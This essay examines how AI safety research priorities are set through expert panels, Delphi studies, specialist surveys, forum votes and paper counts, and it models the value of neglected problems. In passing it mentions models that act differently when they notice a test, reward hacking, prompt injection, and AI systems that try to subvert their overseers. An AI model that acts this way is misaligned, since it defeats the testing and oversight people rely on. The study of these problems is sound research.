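# The Reliability of Crowdsourced Priority-Setting for AI Safety Research

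## What crowdsourced priority-setting is and how AI safety uses it

Crowdsourced priority-setting is a way of deciding which research problems should get more people, money or attention. Many people judge the problems separately, and their answers are combined into a ranking or total. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, the judges may be specialists filling in a survey, readers voting on a discussion forum, or forum members deciding how to split a sum of money. The main alternative is an expert panel, a small group of specialists that judges or deliberates on behalf of everyone else.

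Researchers and funders use crowdsourced priority-setting because they have no established way to tell which problems most deserve more researchers or funding. Much of the work aims to prevent events that have not happened, so nobody can determine which past projects prevented them.

### The field and who steers it

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on what the field should study. The resulting agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers technical research on making AI trustworthy rather than simply more powerful. It leaves out policy research, which many people in the field also consider part of AI safety.

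Even the technical problems have little in common. Four of them come from the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev:

- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Researchers can stage the attack, add a defence and count how often the attack still works.
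- **Dangerous knowledge in open models.** Anyone can download the weights of some models, the numbers that make up the trained network. A developer cannot recall such a model, so researchers look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge that nobody can later train back in.
- **Evaluation awareness.** Some models notice when they are in a test and behave differently. The evaluation group Apollo Research concluded for this reason that its tests of one Claude model could not give reliable evidence of alignment.
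- **Checking the checkers.** AI companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and someone has to find out whether the supervisor deserves trust.

Researchers can learn within an afternoon that a defence against prompt injection fails, but they may need years to learn that a method of using AI supervisors is unsound, especially if the flaw only matters in models more capable than today's.

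The list of AI safety research problems has grown. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's technical agenda to the earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. When O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate research on AI reliability and security in *Expert Survey*, they divided it into 105 areas. Some of that growth comes from dividing the same topics more finely, but no one person knows all 105 areas well.

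No single body sets priorities for AI safety research. Companies direct their own safety teams. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists among Google DeepMind's outputs a report of negative results with sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts) and the team's decision to give the tool lower priority. A small number of people can decide where philanthropic money goes. Longview reported in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it had six AI grantmakers going into 2026. Governments fund research and also bring people together. Singapore organised both conferences, and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes took part.

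Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, shape the field through the projects those mentors offer. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 poll of people at an invitation-only summit, one respondent said most such fellowships act as internships for the AI companies and wanted them to do more.

Individual researchers make their own choices within these limits, and many debate those choices on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Votes there can directly inform a research plan. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) told forum users that their answers would help ground the research agenda of CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion towards all sentient beings.

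### The main forms

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is an example of a research agenda written by an expert panel. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft from existing agendas, among them those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British safety institute. Everyone at the conference could comment in writing or in person, and the writers revised the text several times until they thought it contained points of broad agreement. The final agenda divides research into risk assessment, development and control.

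The document has "priorities" in its title but contains no ranking, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so it gives limited help to a funder who can afford only one project out of dozens. The procedure probably also favours problems that large institutions had already written down. The search for broad agreement would have made it hard to include a problem that only a handful of participants cared about.

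A specialist survey puts the same questions to each expert separately and averages the answers, as O'Brien and colleagues did with 53 people.

In a Delphi study, respondents answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and may then revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. In September 2025, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk they knew about. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the group's answers and other participants' anonymized reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. Anonymity prevents respondents from being swayed by a famous name, but they can still see from the charts what the majority thinks.

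The experts in this study ranked competition between AI developers and dangerous capabilities as jointly the most severe risks. A technical researcher cannot decide what to work on from that ranking alone, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how far extra work would reduce any of the risks. They note that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix.

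In an open vote, almost anyone who wants to can answer. The CaML polls drew 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or roughly 96 per statement. Voters answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Forum karma is the points that a post or user collects from other users' votes. Voters aren't asked a question, such as whether interpretability should get more money, and may upvote a post on interpretability because it is clearly written or because a friend wrote it. The total can still easily be mistaken for a measure of what the community thinks is important. Organisers sometimes rely on similar votes deliberately, as at the February 2026 summit, where they gave prominence to the memos that attendees had voted for.

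Finally, a vote can allocate money directly. In the EA Forum's yearly donation election, users rank organisations and the winners share a fund. *Donation Election 2025 winners* (2025) reports 314 voters and three winners, which split about $15,000. The election was open to every cause, and the winners were an animal welfare fund, a shrimp welfare charity and an anti-malaria charity. It hardly matters as a source of AI safety funding, but it is a working example of allocating money by vote.

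### Between crowd and expert

Few of these exercises can be classed as purely crowd or purely expert. The 53 people in the specialist survey and the 272 in the Delphi study are experts by most standards, but they were also crowds, because they judged individually and the organisers pooled their answers. The Singapore panel had eight core members and about a hundred commenters. In its notice of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Singapore AISI (2025) calls the text a living document and still welcomes views from researchers worldwide.

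In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) openly mixed different forms of priority-setting. They interviewed senior figures, had 14 workshop participants refine and score candidate priorities, asked seven other experts to rate how hard each would be to carry out, and combined the scores and ratings.

The label "expert" also obscures the choice of whom to invite. Before opening its polls to the forum, CaML put 14 of the 15 statements to a panel of 14 researchers. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that the two groups differed most on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (suffering on an enormous scale) matters more than work on x-risks (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2.

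The gap between the panel and the open polls may reflect who was invited to the panel more than what expertise adds. A commenter, Howie Lempel, counted about five panellists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, plus others focused on suffering. He doubted that anyone would describe close to half of alignment's core researchers that way. CaML agreed that its panel leaned towards s-risk. Michael Dickens also sat on the panel and commented under the open polls, so the two groups were not fully separate.

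Small expert samples can miss a whole school of thought by accident. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists but could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential organisation that many of the interviewees criticised. When assessing any ranking, it therefore helps to ask how much the judges knew, how many there were, how they came to take part and whether they saw each other's answers before giving their own.

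### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Judges can assess a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, which all bear on marginal value, the good that the next unit of work would do given the work already under way. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work would bring. Survey designers have to specify that amount, and O'Brien and colleagues chose about $10 million over two years. Neglectedness is how little work the problem gets compared with what it merits.

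*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the same ideas as three questions. How good would it be to solve the problem? What fraction of it would we expect to solve by doubling the resources going into it? How many resources does it already get?

That last question is narrower than neglectedness as defined here, since it covers only the resources a problem receives, not what it merits. The same ambiguity affected voters on CaML's statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, which split forum users more than any other statement. CaML found that people who agreed tended to compare the attention given to animals with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed compared it with how little most of society cares. Both groups could have had the same facts about who works on what.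 Brazilek and colleagues tried to prevent a related confusion in their poll on s-risks with a footnote saying that they meant the best use of the next dollar, not overall importance.

The choice of question can change a ranking almost completely. Gekker and colleagues published one top ten by importance and another by cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against the effort required and how much others already address the area. Only two areas appear on both lists: sharing information about security incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first for importance but did not make the cost-effectiveness list. An online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

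### Reliability and validity

A priority-setting exercise is reliable if repeating it with the same or similar judges gives the same ranking. The ranking is valid if the problems at the top are the best ones to work on, and a reliable exercise can still produce a ranking that isn't valid.

A ranking can be perfectly reliable, in that the same people give the same order each time, and still be wrong. Suppose a funder with one grant to give asks five specialists to rank three problems. In both March and September, they put prompt injection first, evaluation awareness second and the checking of AI supervisors last. All five work on prompt injection, so they know its open questions best and rate it highest both times. But a dozen well-funded teams already work on prompt injection and would gain little from another grant, while two researchers studying AI supervisors have a good experiment and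 no money to run it. The grant would therefore do the most good for the problem ranked last.

Repeating an exercise exposes careless or random answers, but not a mistake that the judges share. A changed answer does not always mean the judges are unreliable, because circumstances may have changed. For example, the 2026 Singapore agenda makes societal resilience a fourth area, when it was only part of another area the year before, and attributes the change to the growth in misuse and malfunctions.

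Validity is harder to test because it requires an independent source for the right answer. McLean's interviewees, who spoke in 2023 and early 2024, were most excited about governance research, black-box testing and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network arrives at its outputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool from mechanistic interpretability. That decision does not settle whether the interviewees chose badly, because one disappointing tool does not discredit a research area, and nobody can observe what the same people would have found had they spent those years on something else.

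How much weight a funder should give a pooled ranking therefore depends on three questions. Can pooled judgement find neglected problems, or does it mostly return those people already know? Does it do better or worse than experts facing the same choice? And how does popularity affect attention when results are so hard to check that a favoured idea can keep attracting readers and money for years before anyone can show that it fails?

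## Why neglected problems differ from important ones

A crowd can judge importance perfectly and still misdirect funding if its members lack a good estimate of how much work is already under way.

### The value of the next researcher

A common model of research assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. If I stands for a problem's importance, T for its tractability and E for the number of researchers on it, the total value of their work is

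V = I × T × log(E)

and the value of one more researcher is the slope of that curve:

dV/dE = I × T ÷ E

Doubling the number of people on a problem therefore halves what the next one adds.

The logarithm comes from not knowing how difficult a problem is. Suppose a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 20 years of work as between 100 and 200. Going from 10 years to 20 then adds the same chance of a solution as going from 100 to 200, with a tenth of the additional work. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, used a model of unknown difficulty to derive a formula for the good done per dollar. The formula resembles the three questions from 80,000 Hours and gives "tractability" a mathematical meaning.

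*The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), also by Cotton-Barratt, extends the prediction to whole fields made up of many dissimilar problems. Cotton-Barratt claims only that expected benefits should "often" approximately follow a logarithm. The supporting data come from drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research, so the formula applies to AI safety only by analogy.

Suppose two problems are equally tractable, so T can be set to 1. Problem A scores 9 for importance and has 300 researchers. Problem B scores 5 and has 20. The next researcher adds 0.03 on A (9 ÷ 300) and 0.25 on B (5 ÷ 20), about eight times as much. Most voters would rank A first, which would be correct as a judgement of importance.

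The formula also defines exactly what it means for a problem to get less work than it merits. Moving researchers from A to B raises the total value until one more researcher would add the same value to either problem, which happens when the ratio of researchers on A to researchers on B is 9 to 5. For the 320 researchers, that means about 206 on A and 114 on B, but B now has less than a fifth of that number.

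All of this depends on knowing that B has 20 researchers. The answer changes with the head-count as follows:

| Researchers on B | Value of the next one on B | Compared with A (0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 17 times |
| 20 | 0.25 | 8 times |
| 40 | 0.125 | 4 times |
| 80 | 0.063 | 2 times |
| 167 | 0.03 | equal |
| 300 | 0.017 | about half |

A voter who believes that B has 20 researchers when it has 40 overstates the case for B by a factor of two but still picks the right problem. The voter picks the wrong problem only if the true number is more than eight times the guess. That can happen when much of the work is done inside companies or under another name.

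Errors about importance are harder to estimate, because the formula treats scores as ratios, which voters may not intend. It counts a 9 as 1.8 times a 5, but a voter who gives A a 9 and B a 5 may mean only that A matters more, or may think it matters twenty times as much. A would have to be more than fifteen times as important as B to deserve the next researcher, and a scale from 1 to 10 can't express that ratio.

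### Where the formula can fail

When E is zero, the formula gives the first researcher infinite value, so any problem that nobody works on would rank above every other. One fix is to add a fixed number to both head-counts, since general research already contributes a little to every problem. With 50 added to each, the next researcher on B is worth about three times as much as the next on A, instead of eight times.

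A more serious objection is that returns may rise before they fall. Early in 2020, nobody had spent anything on a COVID-19 vaccine, yet a million dollars would barely have changed the odds of success, because testing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people costs far more. A research field may likewise need to reach a minimum size before it has shared tools, reviewers and students. Below that size, one extra person working on a neglected problem might achieve almost nothing.

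A funder who suspects such a threshold can compare larger units. Under the formula, a new team of 30 would be worth 9 × log(330 ÷ 300) on A and 5 × log(50 ÷ 20) on B, so it would still be worth about five times as much on B. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they asked specialists about a multimillion-dollar sum. Early work can also be valuable because it attracts later money, even if it solves nothing itself. But none of this helps when reaching the threshold would take more money than the funder could raise.

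Neglect may also be a sign that a problem is hard to solve. In the worked example, perhaps only 20 people work on B because the other 300 looked at it and saw no way to make progress. B would lose its whole advantage if it were about eight times less tractable than A, and researchers' reluctance to work on it is some evidence that it is.

The strength of that evidence depends on why people stay away. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who scored ten research areas in a 2020 forum post, traced much of the pattern to commerce and law. He thought robustness to changing conditions was never very neglected, because companies need it to sell products. He expected research on preventing harmful side effects to stay neglected, partly because legal systems struggle with harms that have no single responsible party. Neither reason has much to do with how hard the problem is.

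The ratings in a later post by Dan Hendrycks and a co-author, part of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, also show no simple link between neglect and difficulty. Hendrycks and his co-author gave adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) the lowest of three grades for neglectedness, because numerous researchers worked on it, and the middle grade for tractability. Power-averseness, or training AI systems not to gather more power than they need, had "a handful of people" working on it and got the same tractability grade. Nobody was working on automated moral philosophy, and it got the lowest tractability grade, as the objection would predict.

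Judges who rate the three factors separately can still count one of them twice. Hendrycks and a co-author argued that power-averseness offered plenty of easy gains because almost nobody had worked on it. Dividing by E in the formula already accounts for those gains, so a judge who also raises tractability (T) for the same reason overrates the problem. The opposite mistake is to lower tractability merely because a field is small.

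The same ratings show how little importance may contribute to a ranking. The first five areas in the post, from power-averseness to adversarial robustness, all have the top grade for importance. When every problem on a list is rated very important, the order depends on tractability and on who is already working on each one.

### What to count and what to judge

Voting is an odd way to measure how neglected a problem is, because the number of people working on it can be counted. The good a solution would do can't be established that way, so it would make more sense to ask the crowd about importance and tractability, then divide their combined estimate by the number of researchers. Some funders instead ask advisers directly for the value of the next grant, which leaves each adviser to do this division privately.

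Even with a count of the people working on a problem, raters must decide what to compare it with. CaML's voters disagreed about this for non-human suffering. Critch faced the same question when scoring human–robot interaction, the study of how people and machines work together. The field was established, and based on its size alone, Critch would have scored its neglect at 3 out of 10 in 2020. The published score was 4 because Critch wanted most AI researchers to move into the field, and it was still short of people by that standard.

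### How much work each area gets

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of papers. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, all accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The models first picked out papers that might concern safety or ethics, then checked how central that concern was and gave each paper one main topic. They identified 2,182 safety papers, with the annual number rising from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

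Three topics made up 72% of the papers: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (shaping a model's behaviour during training). Fourteen papers covered scheming and deception, 11 covered tests for dangerous capabilities, and one covered biological risk.

For people instead of papers, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives rough estimates of full-time staff for many research agendas. The two sources can be set side by side for a few areas, though their boundaries do not match exactly:

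| Area | Safety papers, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) | Full-time staff, 2025 (*Shallow review*) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 100–200 on reverse engineering; 50–100 on sparse coding |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) | 124 | 100+ |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 10 on theory; 10–15 on tools |
| Control | 2 | 5–50 |

Control means getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. The *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs on control from about a year, but judging by papers alone, hardly anyone seems to study it. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, blog posts and company reports, where many AI safety results appear, and a paper on control can end up under another heading when each paper gets only one. A voter relying on conference proceedings would therefore badly overstate how neglected control is.

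The staff estimates have a different weakness. The formula makes the next person in control ten times as valuable if the area has 5 people as if it has 50, so uncertainty about this supposedly countable number can matter as much as the full range of a ten-point importance scale. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used public information. According to their *Methodology* page, the same people and papers can appear under several agendas, so adding up the rows would count some of them twice. They also reorganise the categories from year to year, which makes an area's growth hard to follow, and they do not compile funding figures.

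Head-counts also leave out the work that AI systems do. The *Shallow review* labels its figures for the relative size of companies' safety teams "not counting the AIs".

Even the size of the whole field depends on how safety research is defined. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked risks of AI, reports over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Silva and Oduro count 1,282 for 2025, and their totals imply only 126 for 2021 and 2022 combined. From 2022 to 2025, the field grew a little more than threefold by the broader count and at least tenfold by the narrower one.

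Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition of safety centred on highly capable systems, because companies' safety policies use one. They classed most work on social bias as ethics. Their main concern was racial harm, which only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention. They acknowledge that a finding like this partly follows from the definitions, so they added checks that do not depend on the labels, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm. *Mind the Gap!* counts robustness and explainability as safety, so it finds a larger field.

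Reading the papers introduces some further error. Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on samples, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage in 98% of cases. At the second stage, they agreed on whether safety or ethics was one of the paper's main aims in 85% of cases. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since most papers pass. On a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the second stage scored 0.46. One of the researchers then labelled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original model in 73% of them.

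These errors hardly affect a comparison between interpretability and multi-agent safety, where paper and staff counts both show a large gap, but they matter a great deal for control and for any small area whose members publish mostly outside conferences. The *Shallow review* says it mainly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. A problem nobody has clearly defined may be missing from the table, in which case a voter cannot find it by looking for the smallest number.

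### Critch's scores for 2015, 2020 and 2030

Critch scored ten areas for their neglect in 2015 and 2020 and forecast a score for 2030. The scores were subjective and made with almost no deference to other researchers. Neglect meant a lack of technical progress compared with what was needed, regardless of excitement about the topic. Critch separately scored how much contributions to each area would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad.

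| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and decisions are, was the most neglected of the ten areas in 2020 but scored only 3 for helpfulness. Accountability research, which aims to hold people and companies responsible for what their systems do, was nearly as neglected and scored 8. Someone choosing by neglect alone would have picked agent foundations. Accountability had the stronger case on Critch's numbers, although agent foundations got the highest score for educational value.

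The forecast for interpretability looks accurate so far. Critch expected companies to invest in it because they would need to understand their systems to develop products, and it is now the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count. It is less certain whether its neglect has fallen towards 2 in Critch's sense, because the score concerned progress and a count of papers measures effort. Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders shows that an area can attract many researchers and still be far from the progress it needs.

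Critch also expected agent foundations to grow little in universities. Silva and Oduro found 37 papers on it in six years, or 1.7% of safety research, which is consistent with that prediction. Much of this work appears outside conferences, so the true amount is larger, but the count doesn't suggest rapid growth.

The forecast of 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning and the count of 19 papers on multi-agent safety cover different categories, so the papers don't show that the forecast was badly wrong. Critch was scoring the general technique of training several AI systems together, which companies had their own reasons to develop, and doubted that research on it would become more focused on society. The forecast roughly described a popular technique with little safety work attached to it.

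### Rankings that undo themselves

Critch qualified the forecast for agent foundations by adding that "perhaps posts like this might change that default". A published ranking of neglected problems can send people to the problem at the top, which makes it less neglected.

In the worked example, suppose a ranking puts B first and researchers start moving from A to B. After about 94 have moved, A has 206 people and B has 114, and one more researcher would add the same value to either problem. If 200 move because each decides without knowing what the others will do, A has 100 people and B has 220. One more researcher would then add four times as much value to A as to B.

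Rankings of neglected problems are hard to check because they can draw researchers to the problems they identify. Someone who finds such a problem crowded a few years later might conclude that the voters were wrong to call it neglected, even if it became crowded because researchers acted on the vote. To judge the ranking fairly, one would need to know how many people worked on each problem at the time of the vote and roughly how many moved because of it.

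A problem can also become less neglected for reasons unrelated to a ranking. Hendrycks and the co-author gave honest AI, the effort to make models report what they hold to be true, the top grade for neglectedness, but predicted that the grade would soon fall because machine-learning researchers would readily accept the idea. By 2025, the *Shallow review* estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on lie and deception detectors alone. Agent foundations has remained small despite Critch's post, so naming a field does not always attract many researchers to it.

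Because training and hiring take years, a newcomer should consider how crowded a problem will be when the work is ready, as well as how crowded it is today. Critch's 2030 column was an attempt to account for future crowding. Organizers of a vote could do the same by asking voters to forecast effort, but those guesses would replace a figure that can be counted.

AE Studio, a company with an alignment research team, runs an agenda called "Neglected Approaches." The *Shallow review* describes it as a search for good but overlooked ideas, in which engineers build prototypes for theorists. The team prioritizes methods that would make AI systems both safer and more capable. One project, self-other overlap, tries to increase a model's honesty by making its internal representations of itself and of others more similar.

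AE Studio, with about 15 staff, is probably too small to overcrowd a problem as large as B. If the whole team joined B's 20 researchers, the next person to work on B would still contribute nearly five times as much as the next person to work on A. But a small team that picks ideas because few others pursue them has few outsiders to tell it when an idea was neglected for good reason.

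## Who answers: surveys of AI safety specialists

A problem's importance and tractability are matters of judgement, even when someone has counted the researchers working on it. Between June 2024 and February 2026, four teams asked people who know AI well about its risks or about research to reduce them.

Two of the four are the specialist survey by O'Brien and colleagues and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, whose team was led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, polled their guests on where that community's resources should go. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, surveyed more than 4,000 people who had written AI papers.

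| Survey | Who answered, and when | Main question | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Malicious use |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 mostly technical researchers, December 2024–March 2025 | How important and tractable is each research area? | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow |
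| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI risk, September–November 2025 | How much harm will each risk do by 2030? | Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks (tied) |
| Summit survey | 59 guests, February 2026 | Should each cause get more or less? | Human takeover with the help of AI |

The results can look contradictory. Only 3% of the London respondents named existential risk as their main worry, while the median summit guest saw a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Yet the summit guests leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. These differences come partly from who answered and partly from what the organisers asked.

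### Who got an invitation

O'Brien and colleagues drew up their list of 105 areas from published reviews and conversations with about 15 experts. They picked example papers for each area and invited the first authors, along with specialists they found by other routes. Of the 515 people invited, 53 replied. Someone working on a problem with no literature of its own was less likely to be invited, because the areas and the invitees came largely from the same papers.

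The London team, O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed a much broader group. They collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI categories of a preprint server since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. About 7,600 started the survey, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. The sample includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools in their work. Probably few of the respondents study safety, since only about 3% of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified were about safety.

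To join the Delphi study, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database and asked them to nominate others. Of the 826 people they reached in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. Most of the remaining 109 experts probably came through professional networks or a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a mixed group of risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

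A low response rate distorts a survey's results most when the people who reply differ from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in their questions were more likely to answer. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk worry more about it than their peers do. The summit's organisers said the same of their guests, most of whom had presumably decided before they were invited that these risks deserved their attention.

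Choosing people who know more about safety doesn't solve this problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may convince people, in which case a funder should give more weight to the specialists. But the same correlation would also appear if only people who were already worried read the arguments, and then a survey of specialists would mostly measure the worry that led them to specialize.

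### Judges of their own field

O'Brien and colleagues divided the 105 areas into 20 categories and told respondents to pick the categories they knew. For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

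| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
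| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

A perfect 5 for importance means that every rater strongly agreed with the statement, not that the area matters most. Research that might prevent an accident killing 200 people and research that might prevent human extinction could both get a 5.

The 5.00 average at the top of the table comes from three raters. If one of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the average would have been 4.67 and the promise score about 19.8, putting the area third. A neutral answer would have put it sixth. The area that came sixth, uncovering abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 raters who agreed closely. Its score of 18.59 is more reliable than the top area's 21.25, although this comparison doesn't show how many raters a stable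 ranking needs.

Specialists are asked to rate only their own field because a specialist in computer hardware, for example, may know nothing about multi-agent systems. However, this may lead them to favour the work they do, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check how far this happened because the survey was anonymous. They found that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, and took this as a sign of broad optimism about the field, but one would expect a similar result from people rating a subject they had chosen to work on.

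Simple self-promotion can't explain the whole ranking, however. The respondents who picked the theory of deep learning rated their own subject lowest, with average importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67. The few people who rated the category containing the top area gave another area in it, the theoretical limits of current language models, only 2.33 for importance. Specialists also disagreed sharply about some well-known approaches. Twelve people rated AI systems designed to have mathematically verifiable safety, and their scores varied more than those for any other area.

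A subtler problem is that different people rated different categories. Suppose researchers who design tests for dangerous abilities rate generously, while those who study hardware security rate strictly. Tests would then rank above security even if both groups would put security first when comparing the two directly. No respondent rated the full list, so there is no common baseline for correcting this.

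Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to estimate severity only for the risks they knew, and they warn that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. Their study had far more raters, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Even so, the five risks rated most severe scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, too close for their order to mean much.

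### Areas with too few raters

O'Brien and colleagues left an area out of the ranking if it had two or fewer ratings for either importance or tractability. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. The team had noticed before the survey closed that some categories had few ratings and invited 45 more people from them, but too few replied.

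Such a rule may remove the areas a funder of neglected work would want to find, because the number of people able to rate an area depends partly on how many work on it. The invitations were spread about evenly over the 20 categories, so each had roughly 26 invited specialists. With one in ten replying, that would give each category two or three responses from its own specialists. Further ratings had to come from respondents who picked several categories. A small, isolated area would tend to get fewer of these than one close to popular subjects, and so drop out.

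But an area with few raters may still have many researchers. Fairness has an established research community, whose members may have ignored a survey about severe harm, or doubted that deaths and billions of dollars were the right measure of the harms they study. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that because a large share of respondents were machine-learning academics, the results may have favoured subjects popular in that field over privacy and fairness.

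Two of the missing areas look more like neglected safety problems: methods for limiting the concentration of power through AI, and tests of how well AI systems can do AI research. The three other kinds of test in the same category came second, third and fifth with only three or four raters each, so one or two people skipping a question could have decided whether the AI research tests were ranked at all. A funder should treat all 29 areas as unranked, not as low priorities. The same goes for the 16 research directions that respondents said were missing from the list, which nobody could rate.

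The promise score also leaves out neglectedness in a more direct way. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask how much work an area already gets, so the score does not include the division by current effort in the formula for marginal value. Some respondents may have allowed for neglectedness, since the statement about tractability concerned *additional* money, but there is no way to tell how many. By Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability has about 40 times as many papers as multi-agent safety. Yet multi-agent metrics and evaluations scored 18.35 and checking and applying interpretability methods scored 17.50, so a reader would think the two areas almost equally good places for a grant.

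O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that testing for dangerous capabilities is underfunded relative to its importance. Of the 31 respondents who favoured this group of areas, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money to hire the best people. Five comments are weak evidence for a claim about the funding of a whole field, particularly one in which AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators already work.

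### Hearing from the group before answering

A Delphi study deliberately lets experts influence one another between rounds. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts could correct their misreading of a definition or consider an argument they had overlooked. In the later rounds, they saw both the comments and AI-written summaries of them.

It is unclear how much this changed people's minds, because Saeri and colleagues give no figure for how far the severity estimates moved between rounds. Someone could calculate one from the public data, but small movements would not prove that the experts were confident, because the survey software filled in each person's previous answers and a busy participant could leave them untouched. A narrower spread wouldn't prove persuasion either, because 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all three rounds. If people with unusual views were more likely to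 leave, the group would appear to converge even if nobody changed their mind.

The influence on respondents was less controlled at the Summit on Existential Security, where guests wrote memos for one another before the meeting. The organisers asked them whether the community working on existential risk should give each cause more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The clearest result was +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 guests who let the organisers share their answers, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures", which means work on making the long-run future good as well as ensuring there is one, scored +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

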